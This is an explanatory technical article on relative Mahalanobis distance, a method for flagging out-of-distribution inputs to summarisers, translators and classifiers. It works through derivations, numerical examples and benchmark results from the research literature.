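# Relative Mahalanobis distance: detecting out-of-distribution text by subtracting a general-domain reference score

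## Out-of-distribution inputs and the Mahalanobis distance

Relative Mahalanobis distance is a score for flagging inputs that differ from the text on which a language model learned a particular task. Models can fail badly on such inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a summariser on BBC News articles and then ran it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. One article was about a man in Kansas City who stripped to his underwear and swam in a creek to escape the police. The model summarised it as "All images are copyrighted". It produced the same sentence for a story about a skull-shaped potato crisp, and human raters gave both summaries the lowest mark on the scale. The model's probabilities are little help in detecting such failures, because on the whole it assigned higher probability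 to its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than to those of BBC articles.

The method uses the model's vector representations of text to measure how far an input is from the task's training data. It then subtracts the input's distance to a large general collection of text, so that the score reflects what is unusual for the task rather than for text in general.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the task's training data, and in-domain when it comes from the same one. Saghir (2026) makes explicit in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* that the comparison is with the task, not with everything the model has ever processed. A model trained on web text has very probably processed CNN articles, but they are still OOD if it was then trained to summarise BBC articles.

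Relative to BBC articles, articles from another news publisher are a near shift and chat dialogues are a far shift. Ren and colleagues checked this by measuring vocabulary overlap, the number of distinct words that a test set shares with the BBC training articles divided by the number of distinct words that occur in either. The overlap was 32.4% for unseen BBC articles, 31.1% for CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 10.4% for a set of casual dialogues. By this measure, the articles that set off the copyright sentence were almost indistinguishable from BBC ones.

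The distances use embeddings, the vectors a model computes for an input or an output. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes one vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) in each layer, and a text's embedding is usually the average of these vectors in one layer. Averaging loses information. For example, a text with token vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a text with token vectors (0, 5) and (0, −5) both average to (0, 0), so any distance computed from the average is the same for both. *AP-OOD* (2026) proposes attention pooling instead of the plain average for this reason.

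Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-domain one, with ties counting one half. Suppose three in-domain inputs score 10, 20 and 30, and two OOD inputs score 25 and 40. The 25 is higher than the 10 and the 20, and the 40 is higher than all three, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. If the OOD inputs had scored 5 and 15, only one pair would have been in the right order, and the AUROC would have been 0.17. A value below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to score lower than in-domain ones, so someone who inspects the highest scores first will tend to reach the OOD inputs last.

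This happens with real text. Saghir fitted a distance score to ordinary tweets, treated hateful tweets as OOD, and compared texts of similar length. The AUROC was 0.444, so the score tended to rank ordinary tweets as more OOD than hateful ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 on the same features, which shows that the features did contain information for separating the two groups. Flipping the sign of the distance score would raise its AUROC to 0.556, but knowing to flip it requires labelled OOD examples, which distance scores are meant to do without.

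### From one dimension to many

Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis introduced his distance in 1936, in connection with the comparison of skulls by their measurements. In one dimension it is a familiar quantity. If some measurement has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, a value of 16 lies three standard deviations out, and its squared distance is nine:

((x − μ) / σ)² = ((16 − 10) / 2)² = 9

The division matters because a gap of 6 is large for a quantity that usually varies by 2 but small for one that usually varies by 20.

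Embeddings have hundreds of coordinates. If these were uncorrelated, one could compute the squared distance for each and add them up. In practice many of them rise and fall together, so the calculation needs the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and, everywhere else, a measure of how two coordinates vary together. With μ now the mean vector, the squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) of an embedding z is

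MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Multiplying by the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ is the equivalent of dividing by σ² in one dimension. Computing μ and Σ from the embeddings of in-domain data fits a Gaussian to them, called the task Gaussian. Some authors, including Saghir, take the square root of the whole expression. This does not change the ranking or AUROC of any single distance, but it would matter when one distance is subtracted from another.

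A two-dimensional case shows what the covariance contributes. Let both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 5, and let their covariance be 4. In-domain points then form a long, thin cloud along the rising diagonal. The inverse matrix has 5/9 on its diagonal and −4/9 off it, which gives

MD(x, y) = (5x² − 8xy + 5y²) / 9

Points A (3, 3) and B (3, −3) are both a Euclidean distance of 4.24 from the centre. The MD of A is (45 − 72 + 45) / 9 = 2, while the MD of B is (45 + 72 + 45) / 9 = 18, because A lies along the cloud and B lies across it. Checking one coordinate at a time would miss B's unusual combination of coordinates, since each is only 1.3 standard deviations from the mean.

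Mahalanobis distance also has an advantage over Euclidean distance on text. *Trust The Typical* (2026) compares the two on embeddings of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, and Mahalanobis distance, computed with the safe texts' covariance, separates the groups far better. Together with Saghir's backward result on hateful tweets, this suggests that the choice of embedding and dataset can matter as much as the choice of distance.

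### How large an ordinary distance is

Whether 18 is a large MD depends on the number of dimensions, d. The reason becomes visible if one rotates the axes to line up with the cloud, as Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) do in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. The distance then becomes a sum with one term per direction:

MD(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d

Here lᵢ is how far z lies from the mean along direction i, and λᵢ is the variance of the data in that direction. In the example the variance is 9 along the cloud and 1 across it, so A scores 18/9 = 2 and B scores 18/1 = 18. Each term is the square of the number of standard deviations between z and the mean in that direction. Over the data used to compute the mean and variance, each term averages exactly 1, because variance is the average squared deviation. The sum of the d terms therefore averages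 d, whatever the shape of the cloud.

Calculating the spread around that average does require assuming that the embeddings follow a Gaussian. Each term is then the square of an independent standard normal variable and has variance 2. The variances add up to 2d, so the standard deviation of the MD is √(2d), and the MD follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. In two dimensions, point A's MD of 2 is exactly average, and about 37% of in-domain points lie further out. Only about one in 8,100 lies further out than B.

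Typical MDs are much larger in higher dimensions. The translation model in Ren and colleagues' 2022 experiments had 512-dimensional embeddings. Under the Gaussian assumption, an ordinary in-domain sentence would have an MD of about 512, give or take 32, and roughly one in twenty would exceed 566. An MD of 18, which is extremely high in two dimensions, would be extremely low here, because almost no sentence is that close to the average embedding.

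Real embeddings follow this pattern only loosely. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined image classifiers and found that the lengths of the embedding vectors often varied much more than a Gaussian allows, with heavier tails. This mismatch was associated with poor OOD detection. One model classified images more accurately than another (87.1% against 84.5%), but at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-domain images, it also accepted 58.2% of the OOD images. The other model, whose embeddings were close to Gaussian, accepted 31.3%. Rescaling every embedding to length 1 before fitting improved detection consistently across 44 models. This evidence concerns images, but it is reason enough to check any chi-squared cut-off for text against held-out in-domain data.

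The same arithmetic explains the backward ranking of hateful tweets. Without assuming the data are Gaussian, Saghir splits the average MD of any group of inputs into a centre term, which is the MD of the group's own mean, and a spread term, which grows with the scatter of the group around that mean. For the in-domain data, the centre term is 0 and the spread term is d. In the two-dimensional example, an OOD group with its mean at (2, 2) and points scattered half as widely as the in-domain ones has a centre term of 0.89 and a spread term of 0.5. Its average MD is therefore 1.39, below the in-domain average of 2, even though its mean is away from the in-domain mean. Saghir found the same pattern in the hateful tweets, which had a more distant centre and were more tightly clustered. Averages do not strictly determine how individual pairs rank, but the averages and the pairwise rankings agreed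 in all eight of Saghir's comparisons.

### From image classifiers to text

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced MD as a detector for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They worked with image classifiers, whose embeddings form one cluster per class, so a single mean might fall in the empty space between clusters. They therefore computed a mean for each class and one shared covariance matrix from the deviations of all training images from their own class means. The score of a new image is its MD to the closest class. They justified the shared covariance on theoretical grounds. If every class is a Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities have the same form as those of a softmax classifier, the standard final layer that turns a network's outputs into probabilities.

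In one test by Lee and colleagues, the network had learned to sort photographs into ten categories, and photographs of house numbers served as OOD inputs. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the in-domain images, the classifier's confidence detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain MD score detected 55%. Adding a small perturbation to each image and a weighted combination of scores from several layers raised this to 96%, partly because the method was tuned on examples of the house numbers. When they tuned on artificially perturbed in-domain images instead, the rate fell to 76%. Müller and Hein note that later work has mostly kept the distance and dropped the lower layers.

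Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied the same formula to text. Their inputs were requests to a dialogue system, which has to recognise the user's intent (such as asking for the weather) and reject requests it does not support. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents, MD on embeddings from a fine-tuned RoBERTa model reached an AUROC of 0.984, against 0.971 for the same model's softmax confidence. The difference is noticeable in use. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the unsupported requests, MD wrongly rejected 6.8% of the supported ones, and softmax confidence wrongly rejected 11.6%. Euclidean distance did far worse than MD.

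Podolskiy and colleagues traced the success to the geometry that fine-tuning produces. Supported requests cluster tightly around their 150 class means, and the clusters span only about as many directions as there are classes. In the remaining directions, supported requests hardly vary. MD divides by the variance in each direction, so an unsupported request's score rises sharply if it deviates even slightly in these low-variance directions. The effect was absent in RoBERTa before fine-tuning.

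They also tried a version with a single mean for all classes, which did about as well and was more robust when training data were scarce. A single mean suits summarisers and translators, whose training data are pairs of texts without classes. In the 2022 work on summarisation, Ren and colleagues therefore fitted one Gaussian to the embeddings of the training inputs and another to those of the human-written outputs.

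Most of the remaining errors in the dialogue tests involved OOD requests that resembled an in-domain intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message", which the system could not do. On SNIPS, a smaller dataset, results dropped sharply whenever one of two related intents was in-domain and the other OOD. MD worked best when OOD requests were clearly different from in-domain ones. In the same year, Ren, Fort and colleagues set out to fix its weakness on near shifts.

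## Why distance to the task data misses small shifts

MD adds one term for every direction of the embedding space, so a shift that changes only a few terms can go undetected in the total. In their 2021 paper, Ren and colleagues worked out which terms change for a network they had trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Their OOD inputs came from CIFAR-10, which has ten different categories. This is a near shift because both sets come from the same larger collection, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark study of OOD detectors. In Ren and colleagues' test, MD reached an AUROC of only 0.75.

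### A few informative directions among many

The analysis starts from the sum l₁²/λ₁ + … + l_d²/λ_d. Each term corresponds to one eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and λᵢ is the variance in that direction, with the largest variance first. Ren and colleagues averaged each term over the test images of each dataset. The averages were clearly higher for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-100 in the top 120 directions, but about the same in the later ones. Because MD counts low-variance directions as much as the others, the later directions make up a large part of every image's total. Their random variation from image to image obscures the difference in the top 120.

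To test this explanation, they simulated data simple enough to check by hand. Each point has 1,024 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.25. The two in-domain classes have means of −1 and +1 in the first coordinate, and the OOD points have means of −3 and +3 there. Every group has a mean of 0 in the other 1,023 coordinates.

An OOD point at 3 lies 2 away from the nearer class mean, which is eight standard deviations, so the first coordinate adds 8² = 64 to its MD. On its own this coordinate would separate the groups perfectly. But in-domain points have an average MD of 1,024 with a standard deviation of √2048, or about 45. The OOD points average 64 more, with a slightly larger standard deviation of 48. If one draws a random point from each group, the difference between their MDs averages 64 and has a standard deviation of 66. With Φ(x) as the probability that a standard normal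 variable is below x, this gives

AUROC ≈ Φ(64 / √(45² + 48²)) ≈ Φ(0.97) ≈ 0.83

Ren and colleagues measured 0.831. The match is a little lucky, since they had only 200 test points per group and sampling error alone could move the result by 0.02. The outcome also depends strongly on the number of uninformative coordinates. By the same formula, an eight-sigma shift gives an AUROC of about 0.99 in 100 dimensions and 0.63 in 10,000.

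All this assumes that the means and covariance are known exactly. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated what happens when a detector has to estimate them. They also shifted the OOD points by eight standard deviations, but in 2,000 dimensions, where the formula gives an AUROC of 0.76. With 1,000 training points in each of two classes, the AUROC was about 0.5. A training set this small cannot determine the covariance matrix, and some directions get an estimated variance of zero. With 10,000 points per class, the AUROC improved markedly. MD can therefore miss a near shift because the training set is too small.

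### Subtracting the pooled distance

The fix of Ren and colleagues is to fit a second Gaussian to the same training embeddings while ignoring the class labels. Its mean μ₀ is the average of all the embeddings, and its covariance Σ₀ measures their spread around that one mean. The new score is

RMD(z) = minₖ MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z)

Here MDₖ is the distance to class k, computed from that class's mean and the shared within-class covariance Σ, as in Lee and colleagues' detector. MD₀ is the distance to the pooled Gaussian. Ren and colleagues arrived at this version, pooled-class RMD, by analogy with likelihood ratios. A later version subtracts the distance to a separate general dataset instead.

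The two covariance matrices have a simple relationship:

Σ₀ = Σ + B

where B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. Suppose that all the classes have the same mean in some coordinate, and that this coordinate is uncorrelated with the others. B then adds nothing there. Both Gaussians have the same centre and the same variance in that coordinate, so it contributes equally to both distances and the subtraction removes it. Where the class means differ, the pooled Gaussian is wider than the class Gaussian. MD₀ is then less sensitive than MDₖ to a deviation in that coordinate, and much of the deviation survives.

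The subtraction leaves at most K − 1 directions, where K is the number of classes. The deviations of the class means from their overall mean span no more directions than that, and after a rescaling that turns Σ into the identity matrix, everything perpendicular to them cancels exactly. For CIFAR-100 this leaves at most 99 directions, however long the embedding is. These are not the same axes as the top 120 eigenvectors, but there are a similar number of them. When Ren and colleagues repeated their plot with RMD, the later directions contributed almost nothing, while the top ones still separated the datasets.

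In the simulation there are two classes, so one direction survives. The pooled Gaussian has a mean of 0 in the first coordinate and a variance of 0.0625 + 1 = 1.0625, where the 1 comes from the class means at −1 and +1. Leaving out the coordinates that cancel, an OOD point at 3 and an in-domain point at 1 score

OOD: (3 − 1)² / 0.0625 − 3² / 1.0625 = 64 − 8.5 = 55.5

in-domain: (1 − 1)² / 0.0625 − 1² / 1.0625 = 0 − 0.9 = −0.9

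With the random variation in the first coordinate included, in-domain scores average about 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4, and OOD scores average 56 with a standard deviation of 15. The two sets of scores almost never overlap, and Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 1.

In explaining this result in the appendix, they mistakenly state that the difference between the two fits is "nearly 0" for an OOD input because neither Gaussian fits it. Both do fit badly, but by very different amounts (64 and 8.5), and this gap makes the score large. Their histogram agrees with the calculation, since the in-domain scores cluster around zero and the OOD scores are clearly positive.

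The pooled distance is a poor detector by itself, with an AUROC of 0.529 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, hardly better than chance. Subtracting it from the class distance is useful because the two share much of the same random variation.

### Results for networks trained from scratch

Ren and colleagues tested the score on the CIFAR comparison in both directions and on DNA. In the DNA task, a network classified 250-letter sequences into ten classes of bacteria, and the OOD sequences came from 60 other classes. Zhang and colleagues later tested both scores on their own networks for the CIFAR datasets and for a 200-category subset of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. For the full 1,000 categories, they used a publicly available network. Each of their figures is an average over two near-shift datasets. The last column gives the AUROC of the classifier's softmax confidence, the usual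 baseline.

| Study | In-domain data | MD | Pooled-class RMD | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| Ren and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Ren and colleagues | Bacterial DNA | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.587 | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.842 | 0.898 | 0.880 |
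| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet, 200 categories | 0.619 | 0.826 | 0.833 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 0.554 | 0.770 | 0.760 |

RMD beats MD in every row, often by a wide margin. It is also steadier, since the two studies' CIFAR-100 results differ by less than one point for RMD but by 16 for MD. RMD's gains over softmax confidence are small, and it is slightly behind in two rows. For a classifier trained from scratch, then, the subtraction mostly corrects a defect in MD, making it perform about as well as softmax confidence, which is simpler.

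The DNA result also depends on how long the network is trained. After 50,000 steps, MD had an AUROC of 0.662, close to RMD's final 0.690. By step 500,000, MD's AUROC had fallen to 0.531, even though the network's accuracy on new in-domain sequences had risen from 82.2% to 85.7%. RMD rose along with the accuracy and then levelled off. Without OOD examples, one could not tell that the earlier, less accurate network was better for MD.

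The gain also varies with the network. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) found that on ImageNet near shifts the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.554 to 0.767 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but only from 0.790 to 0.800 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.752 to 0.782 for Swin-T, both transformers. Ren and colleagues likewise found little or no benefit in most of their tests on public pre-trained networks that they had fine-tuned.

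For ResNet-50, the explanation may include variation in embedding length as well as uninformative directions. Rescaling every embedding to length 1, as Müller and Hein propose, raised the near-shift AUROC to 0.747 without any subtraction. On far shifts it did much better than RMD, with an AUROC of 0.951 against 0.862. An unusually long embedding tends to increase both distances in RMD, so subtracting one from the other may remove some of the variation in length.

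Pooled-class RMD also keeps MD's assumption that all classes have the same covariance, which is inaccurate but hard to improve on. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, found that the covariances of ImageNet classes differ by more than sampling error would produce. They tried estimating a full covariance matrix for each class while pulling the estimates towards a common one. On near shifts, this did slightly better than RMD for CIFAR-10 (0.906 against 0.898) but much worse for ImageNet (0.707 against 0.800), where a full matrix per class has too many parameters for the data. A simpler version with only a variance for each coordinate reached 0.806 on ImageNet, slightly above RMD.

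### Dropping directions instead

If only some directions are informative, a score could leave out the rest. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) had already defined such a score, the partial Mahalanobis distance, which sums lᵢ²/λᵢ over a chosen subset of directions.

Ren and colleagues tested the partial distance on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 with every possible cut-off. As they added directions, starting with the highest-variance ones, the AUROC rose to a peak of 0.797 at 76 directions and then declined. RMD, which needs no cut-off, reached 0.811 on the same task. The comparison also favours the partial distance, because finding its best cut-off required labelled OOD images. When they instead removed the highest-variance directions first, the AUROC fell as they removed more, which supports their diagnosis.

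Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the opposite on a far shift. Their network classified CIFAR-10 images, and the OOD inputs were photographs of house numbers. The top nine directions gave an AUROC of 0.881, while the other 503 gave 0.941, as good as all 512 together (0.939). Yet those lower directions held little information about the classes. In a related test, a classifier using only the lower directions was right 20.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for one using only the top nine. The best cut-off for one shift can therefore be close to the worst for another. RMD avoids choosing a cut-off, but only by always favouring the directions in which the classes differ.

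### Shifts that the subtraction removes

Subtracting MD₀ can hide a shift that MD detects. Suppose we change the simulation so that the OOD points have the same first coordinate as the in-domain ones but are moved by eight standard deviations in the second coordinate, where both classes have a mean of 0. MD still rises by 64, and its AUROC is still 0.83. But MD₀ also rises by 64, so RMD does not change and its AUROC drops to 0.5.

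Real embeddings do carry information in such directions. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) divides image embeddings into a part that separates the classes and a part that the classes share. The shared part is close to the part that pooled-class RMD cancels. Distance in the shared part alone detected OOD images better than some scores based on the classifier's output, and the final method uses both parts. In medical images, *MaRS* (2026) reports that in-domain and OOD data were separated mostly in low-variance directions. Podolskiy and colleagues' dialogue requests, described earlier, behaved similarly. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) examined a range of newer image models and found no common pattern. Some needed only a few top directions for good detection, others needed most of them, and one vision transformer did best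 with mainly the low-variance ones. The figure of 120 directions therefore describes one network on one pair of datasets.

In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, this loss did not outweigh the gain. RMD beat MD on far shifts as well, for instance by 0.829 to 0.694 on CIFAR-100. There is still a trade-off with other methods. With the 1,000-category ImageNet as the task data, ViM, a detector that combines the classifier's outputs with the part of the embedding outside its main directions, scored higher than RMD on far shifts (0.927 to 0.864) but lower on near shifts (0.721 to 0.770).

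RMD also misses some of the information in the directions it keeps. Shin and Kim argue that near-shift images activate the features of their predicted class much as real members of that class do, and differ only in finer ways. They therefore select 16 directions for each class, measure an MD within them, and add it to another detector's score. Adding it to RMD raised the near-shift AUROC for ResNet-50 from 0.767 to 0.805.

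Pooled-class RMD doesn't work for a summariser or translator. Summarisation and translation have no classes, so the task Gaussian and the pooled Gaussian are the same, and every input scores exactly zero. A useful score requires a second Gaussian fitted to different data.

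## What subtracting a reference distance computes

For summarisers and translators, Ren and colleagues fitted the second Gaussian in 2022 to a large, broad dataset that stands in for text of every kind. They used C4, a collection of English web pages, for summarisation, and ParaCrawl, a collection of English–French sentence pairs from the web, for translation. The same model computes the embeddings of the task data and the reference data. If the task Gaussian has mean μ and covariance Σ, and the reference Gaussian has mean μ_ref and covariance Σ_ref, the score is

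RMD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ_ref)ᵀ Σ_ref⁻¹ (z − μ_ref)

This is general-reference RMD, and a higher value means more OOD. The pooled-class version cancels whatever the classes have in common, while this one cancels deviations that are about as unusual for web text as for the task. For example, an article with unusual length or formatting is far from both typical BBC articles and typical web pages, so both distances rise, and subtracting one from the other removes part of the increase.

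### The likelihood ratio behind the score

The idea of correcting for general rarity comes from Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They found that generative models, which assign a probability to a whole input, often gave OOD inputs higher probabilities than in-distribution ones. A model trained on small pictures of clothing assigned higher probabilities to pictures of handwritten digits, so treating improbable pictures as OOD gave an AUROC of only 0.089. The probabilities mostly followed the share of empty background pixels, with a correlation of 0.85. A model of bacterial DNA had a similar problem. Its probabilities depended heavily on the proportion of G and C letters in a sequence, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and its AUROC was 0.626.

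They therefore treated each input x as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, generated independently, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). In text, the background might be the very common words and the semantic part the words that carry the topic. Nobody has to separate the two parts by hand. Instead, they trained a second model p₀ on corrupted copies of the same training data, usually with 10% to 20% of the positions changed at random. This destroys most of the specific patterns but preserves the general statistics. If both models assign about the same probability to the background, it cancels:

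log p(x) − log p₀(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)

Suppose a long in-domain text has a log-probability of −300 for its common words and −40 for its topical words, while a short OOD text has −100 and −70. The totals are −340 and −170, so the OOD text scores far higher. If the background model assigns −300 and −60 to the first text and −100 and −65 to the second, subtracting its totals leaves +20 and −5, and the in-domain text scores higher.

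The correction raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits, from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against photographs of house numbers, and from 0.626 to 0.755 for DNA. Ren and colleagues needed examples from other OOD datasets to choose the corruption rate. On DNA, the full likelihood ratio detected OOD inputs better than pooled-class RMD later did, but it needs two generative models.

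*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists finding the background statistics and training a density model for them as the method's remaining difficulty. For language models, both networks may already exist. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares a fine-tuned model's probabilities with those of the pre-trained model it came from, which requires no additional training.

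RMD applies the same idea to embeddings, with two Gaussians in place of the two generative models. More flexible densities do not necessarily work better. In 2021, Ren and colleagues tried normalising flows, neural networks that can represent non-Gaussian densities, on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Subtracting the reference score raised their AUROC from 0.761 to 0.783, still below the 0.810 of Gaussian RMD.

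### From two densities to one difference

The logarithm of a Gaussian density in d dimensions is

log p(z) = −½ [MD(z) + log|Σ| + d log 2π]

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix, a measure of how much volume the cloud of points occupies. Subtracting the task's log-density from the reference's removes the last term and leaves

log p_ref(z) − log p_task(z) = ½ [RMD(z) − c], with c = log|Σ_ref| − log|Σ|

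RMD is therefore twice the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant c. Because c is the same for every input, leaving it out doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC, but it does change what a particular score means. An input has equal density under the task and reference Gaussians when RMD = c, and higher density under the reference Gaussian only when RMD > c.

In their 2022 paper, Ren and colleagues instead use zero as the dividing line, with negative scores suggesting in-domain inputs and positive ones OOD inputs. In high dimensions this can go badly wrong. Suppose both Gaussians have their mean at the origin of a 1,024-dimensional space, and every coordinate has a variance of 1 for the task and 1.1 for the reference. Then

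RMD(z) = |z|² − |z|²/1.1 = |z|²/11

The score is positive everywhere except at the centre, so the rule would flag practically every input. In-domain points have an average squared length of 1,024 and score about 93, while reference points average about 1,126 and score about 102. The two densities are equal where the score is c = 1,024 × log 1.1 ≈ 98, and a threshold there misclassifies about 14% of each group.

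The average score is at most c for in-domain data and at least c for reference data, whatever the means and covariances, even if neither dataset is Gaussian. But c can take almost any value. It is negative when the in-domain data occupy more volume than the reference data, and a threshold of zero may then be too lenient.

Pooled-class RMD also has this offset, but it tends to be smaller because fewer directions contribute. In the two-class simulation described earlier, the pooled variance was 17 times the class variance in one coordinate and equal to it in the rest, so c is log 17 ≈ 2.8. If the means and covariances are exact, a threshold of zero would flag about 32% of the in-domain points, and a threshold of 2.8 would flag about 5%.

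Even c is the best threshold only if OOD inputs are as common as in-domain ones and both kinds of error are equally bad. If only 1% of inputs are OOD, the score at which an input is equally likely to be in-domain or OOD rises by 2 log 99 ≈ 9.2. In the 1,024-dimensional example, it rises to about 107, and only about one reference point in six scores higher. In practice, setting the threshold from the scores of held-out in-domain data is safer.

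### How much of a deviation survives

The effect of the subtraction is easiest to see when the two Gaussians have the same mean and their axes line up. Let λᵢ be the task variance in direction i, ρᵢ the reference variance, and lᵢ the distance from the mean in that direction. Then

RMD(z) = Σᵢ (1 − λᵢ/ρᵢ) · lᵢ²/λᵢ

where the sum runs over all directions. Each term of the ordinary MD now has a weight of 1 − λᵢ/ρᵢ. The weight is 0.9 where general text varies ten times as much as the task data, 0.5 where it varies twice as much, and 0 where the two vary equally.

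Suppose one direction reflects formatting, with a variance of 1 for the task and 1.25 for the reference, and another reflects topic, with variances of 1 and 9. An on-topic article with strange formatting deviates by 6 in the first direction, and a well-formatted article on a foreign topic deviates by 4 in the second:

strange formatting: MD = 36, RMD = 36 − 36/1.25 = 7.2

foreign topic: MD = 16, RMD = 16 − 16/9 = 14.2

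MD ranks the badly formatted article as more OOD, while RMD ranks the off-topic one higher. The formatting still contributes 7.2, and real scores may also keep some of this sensitivity to formatting. In one test, Ren and colleagues removed the sentences of a news article one at a time and recorded how its OOD score changed. Removing embedded tweets with emojis lowered the score, while removing sentences of the main text raised it.

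Subtraction changes the ranking only when the weights differ between directions or the means differ. In the 1,024-dimensional example every weight is 1/11, so RMD is MD divided by 11. Both scores separate in-domain from reference points with an AUROC of 0.94.

A weight can also be negative. If the task varies more than the reference in some direction, moving away from the task data in that direction lowers the score. Take a single dimension in which both means are 0, the task variance is 4 and the reference variance is 1. A point at 10 gets

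RMD = 10²/4 − 10²/1 = 25 − 100 = −75

The point is five standard deviations from the task mean, further than all but about one in 1.7 million in-domain points, so plain MD would flag it. But it is ten standard deviations from the reference mean, so the task Gaussian fits it much better than the reference Gaussian does, and its relative score is strongly in-domain. The relative score only measures how much better one Gaussian fits than the other, so it can't show that both fit badly.

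Such a blind spot could arise if, for example, someone cut all the reference texts to the same length while the task inputs ranged from one line to several pages. One can check for it by computing the eigenvalues of Σ_ref⁻¹Σ. If an eigenvalue is above 1, the task varies more than the reference along the corresponding eigenvector. Pooled-class RMD never has this problem, because the pooled covariance is at least as large as the within-class covariance in every direction.

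### When the ratio is the best possible test

Suppose in-domain inputs come from p_task and OOD inputs come from p_ref. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding the likelihood ratio p_ref/p_task then catches the most OOD inputs of any test that wrongly flags the same share of in-domain inputs. If both distributions are Gaussian with known means and covariances, RMD ranks inputs in the same order as this ratio, so no other function of the embedding can do better.

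*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that scoring inputs by their density under the in-domain distribution is equivalent to using the best possible classifier for telling in-domain data from uniform noise. For a Gaussian, density and MD rank inputs the same way. So plain MD is the best test if OOD embeddings are spread evenly over the space, while RMD is best if they are distributed like embeddings of general text. RMD's assumption is more plausible for a summariser that receives arbitrary web pages. But many real shifts have a single source, such as another newspaper or a chat service, and match neither assumption.

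A small calculation shows what is at stake. Let the task have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, and let the reference have a variance of 4 in 20 of them and 1.25 in the other 80. The OOD inputs differ from the in-domain ones only by a shift of six standard deviations in one direction. Approximating the distributions of the scores by normal curves gives

| Direction of the shift | AUROC of MD | AUROC of RMD |
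|---|---|---|
| One of the 20 where general text varies much more | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| One of the 80 where it varies slightly more | 0.94 | 0.82 |

MD treats both shifts alike. RMD does better than MD on the first shift because it reduces the random variation from the other 80 directions, and worse on the second because it removes most of the shift.

A broad web collection will probably contain some text that resembles the task data. With exact densities, this would not change the ranking. If a tenth of the reference data is in-domain and the rest is OOD, the ratio p_ref/p_task equals 0.1 + 0.9 × p_OOD/p_task, which ranks inputs in the same order as p_OOD/p_task. However, a single Gaussian fitted to such a mixture may describe it poorly.

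### Equal covariances give a linear classifier

If the task and the reference have the same covariance Σ, the quadratic terms in z are identical and cancel:

RMD(z) = 2(μ_ref − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z + μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ − μ_refᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_ref

The remaining expression is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant. The offset c is zero in this case, so half of RMD is the log-odds that an input comes from the reference data, assuming both origins are equally likely beforehand. Logistic regression also models the log-odds as a weighted sum plus a constant, but it learns the weights directly from examples of the two groups instead of computing them from means and a covariance matrix. Ren and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell task embeddings from reference embeddings and used its logit as an alternative OOD score, the binary-classifier score. With equal covariances and enough Gaussian data,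 the two methods should give almost the same answer.

When the covariances differ, RMD keeps its quadratic terms and can use differences in spread as well as in position. In the 1,024-dimensional example, the means coincide, so no linear score can do better than chance, but RMD reaches 0.94. This extra flexibility requires estimating about 1.05 million numbers for the two Gaussians, compared with 1,025 for logistic regression in the same space.

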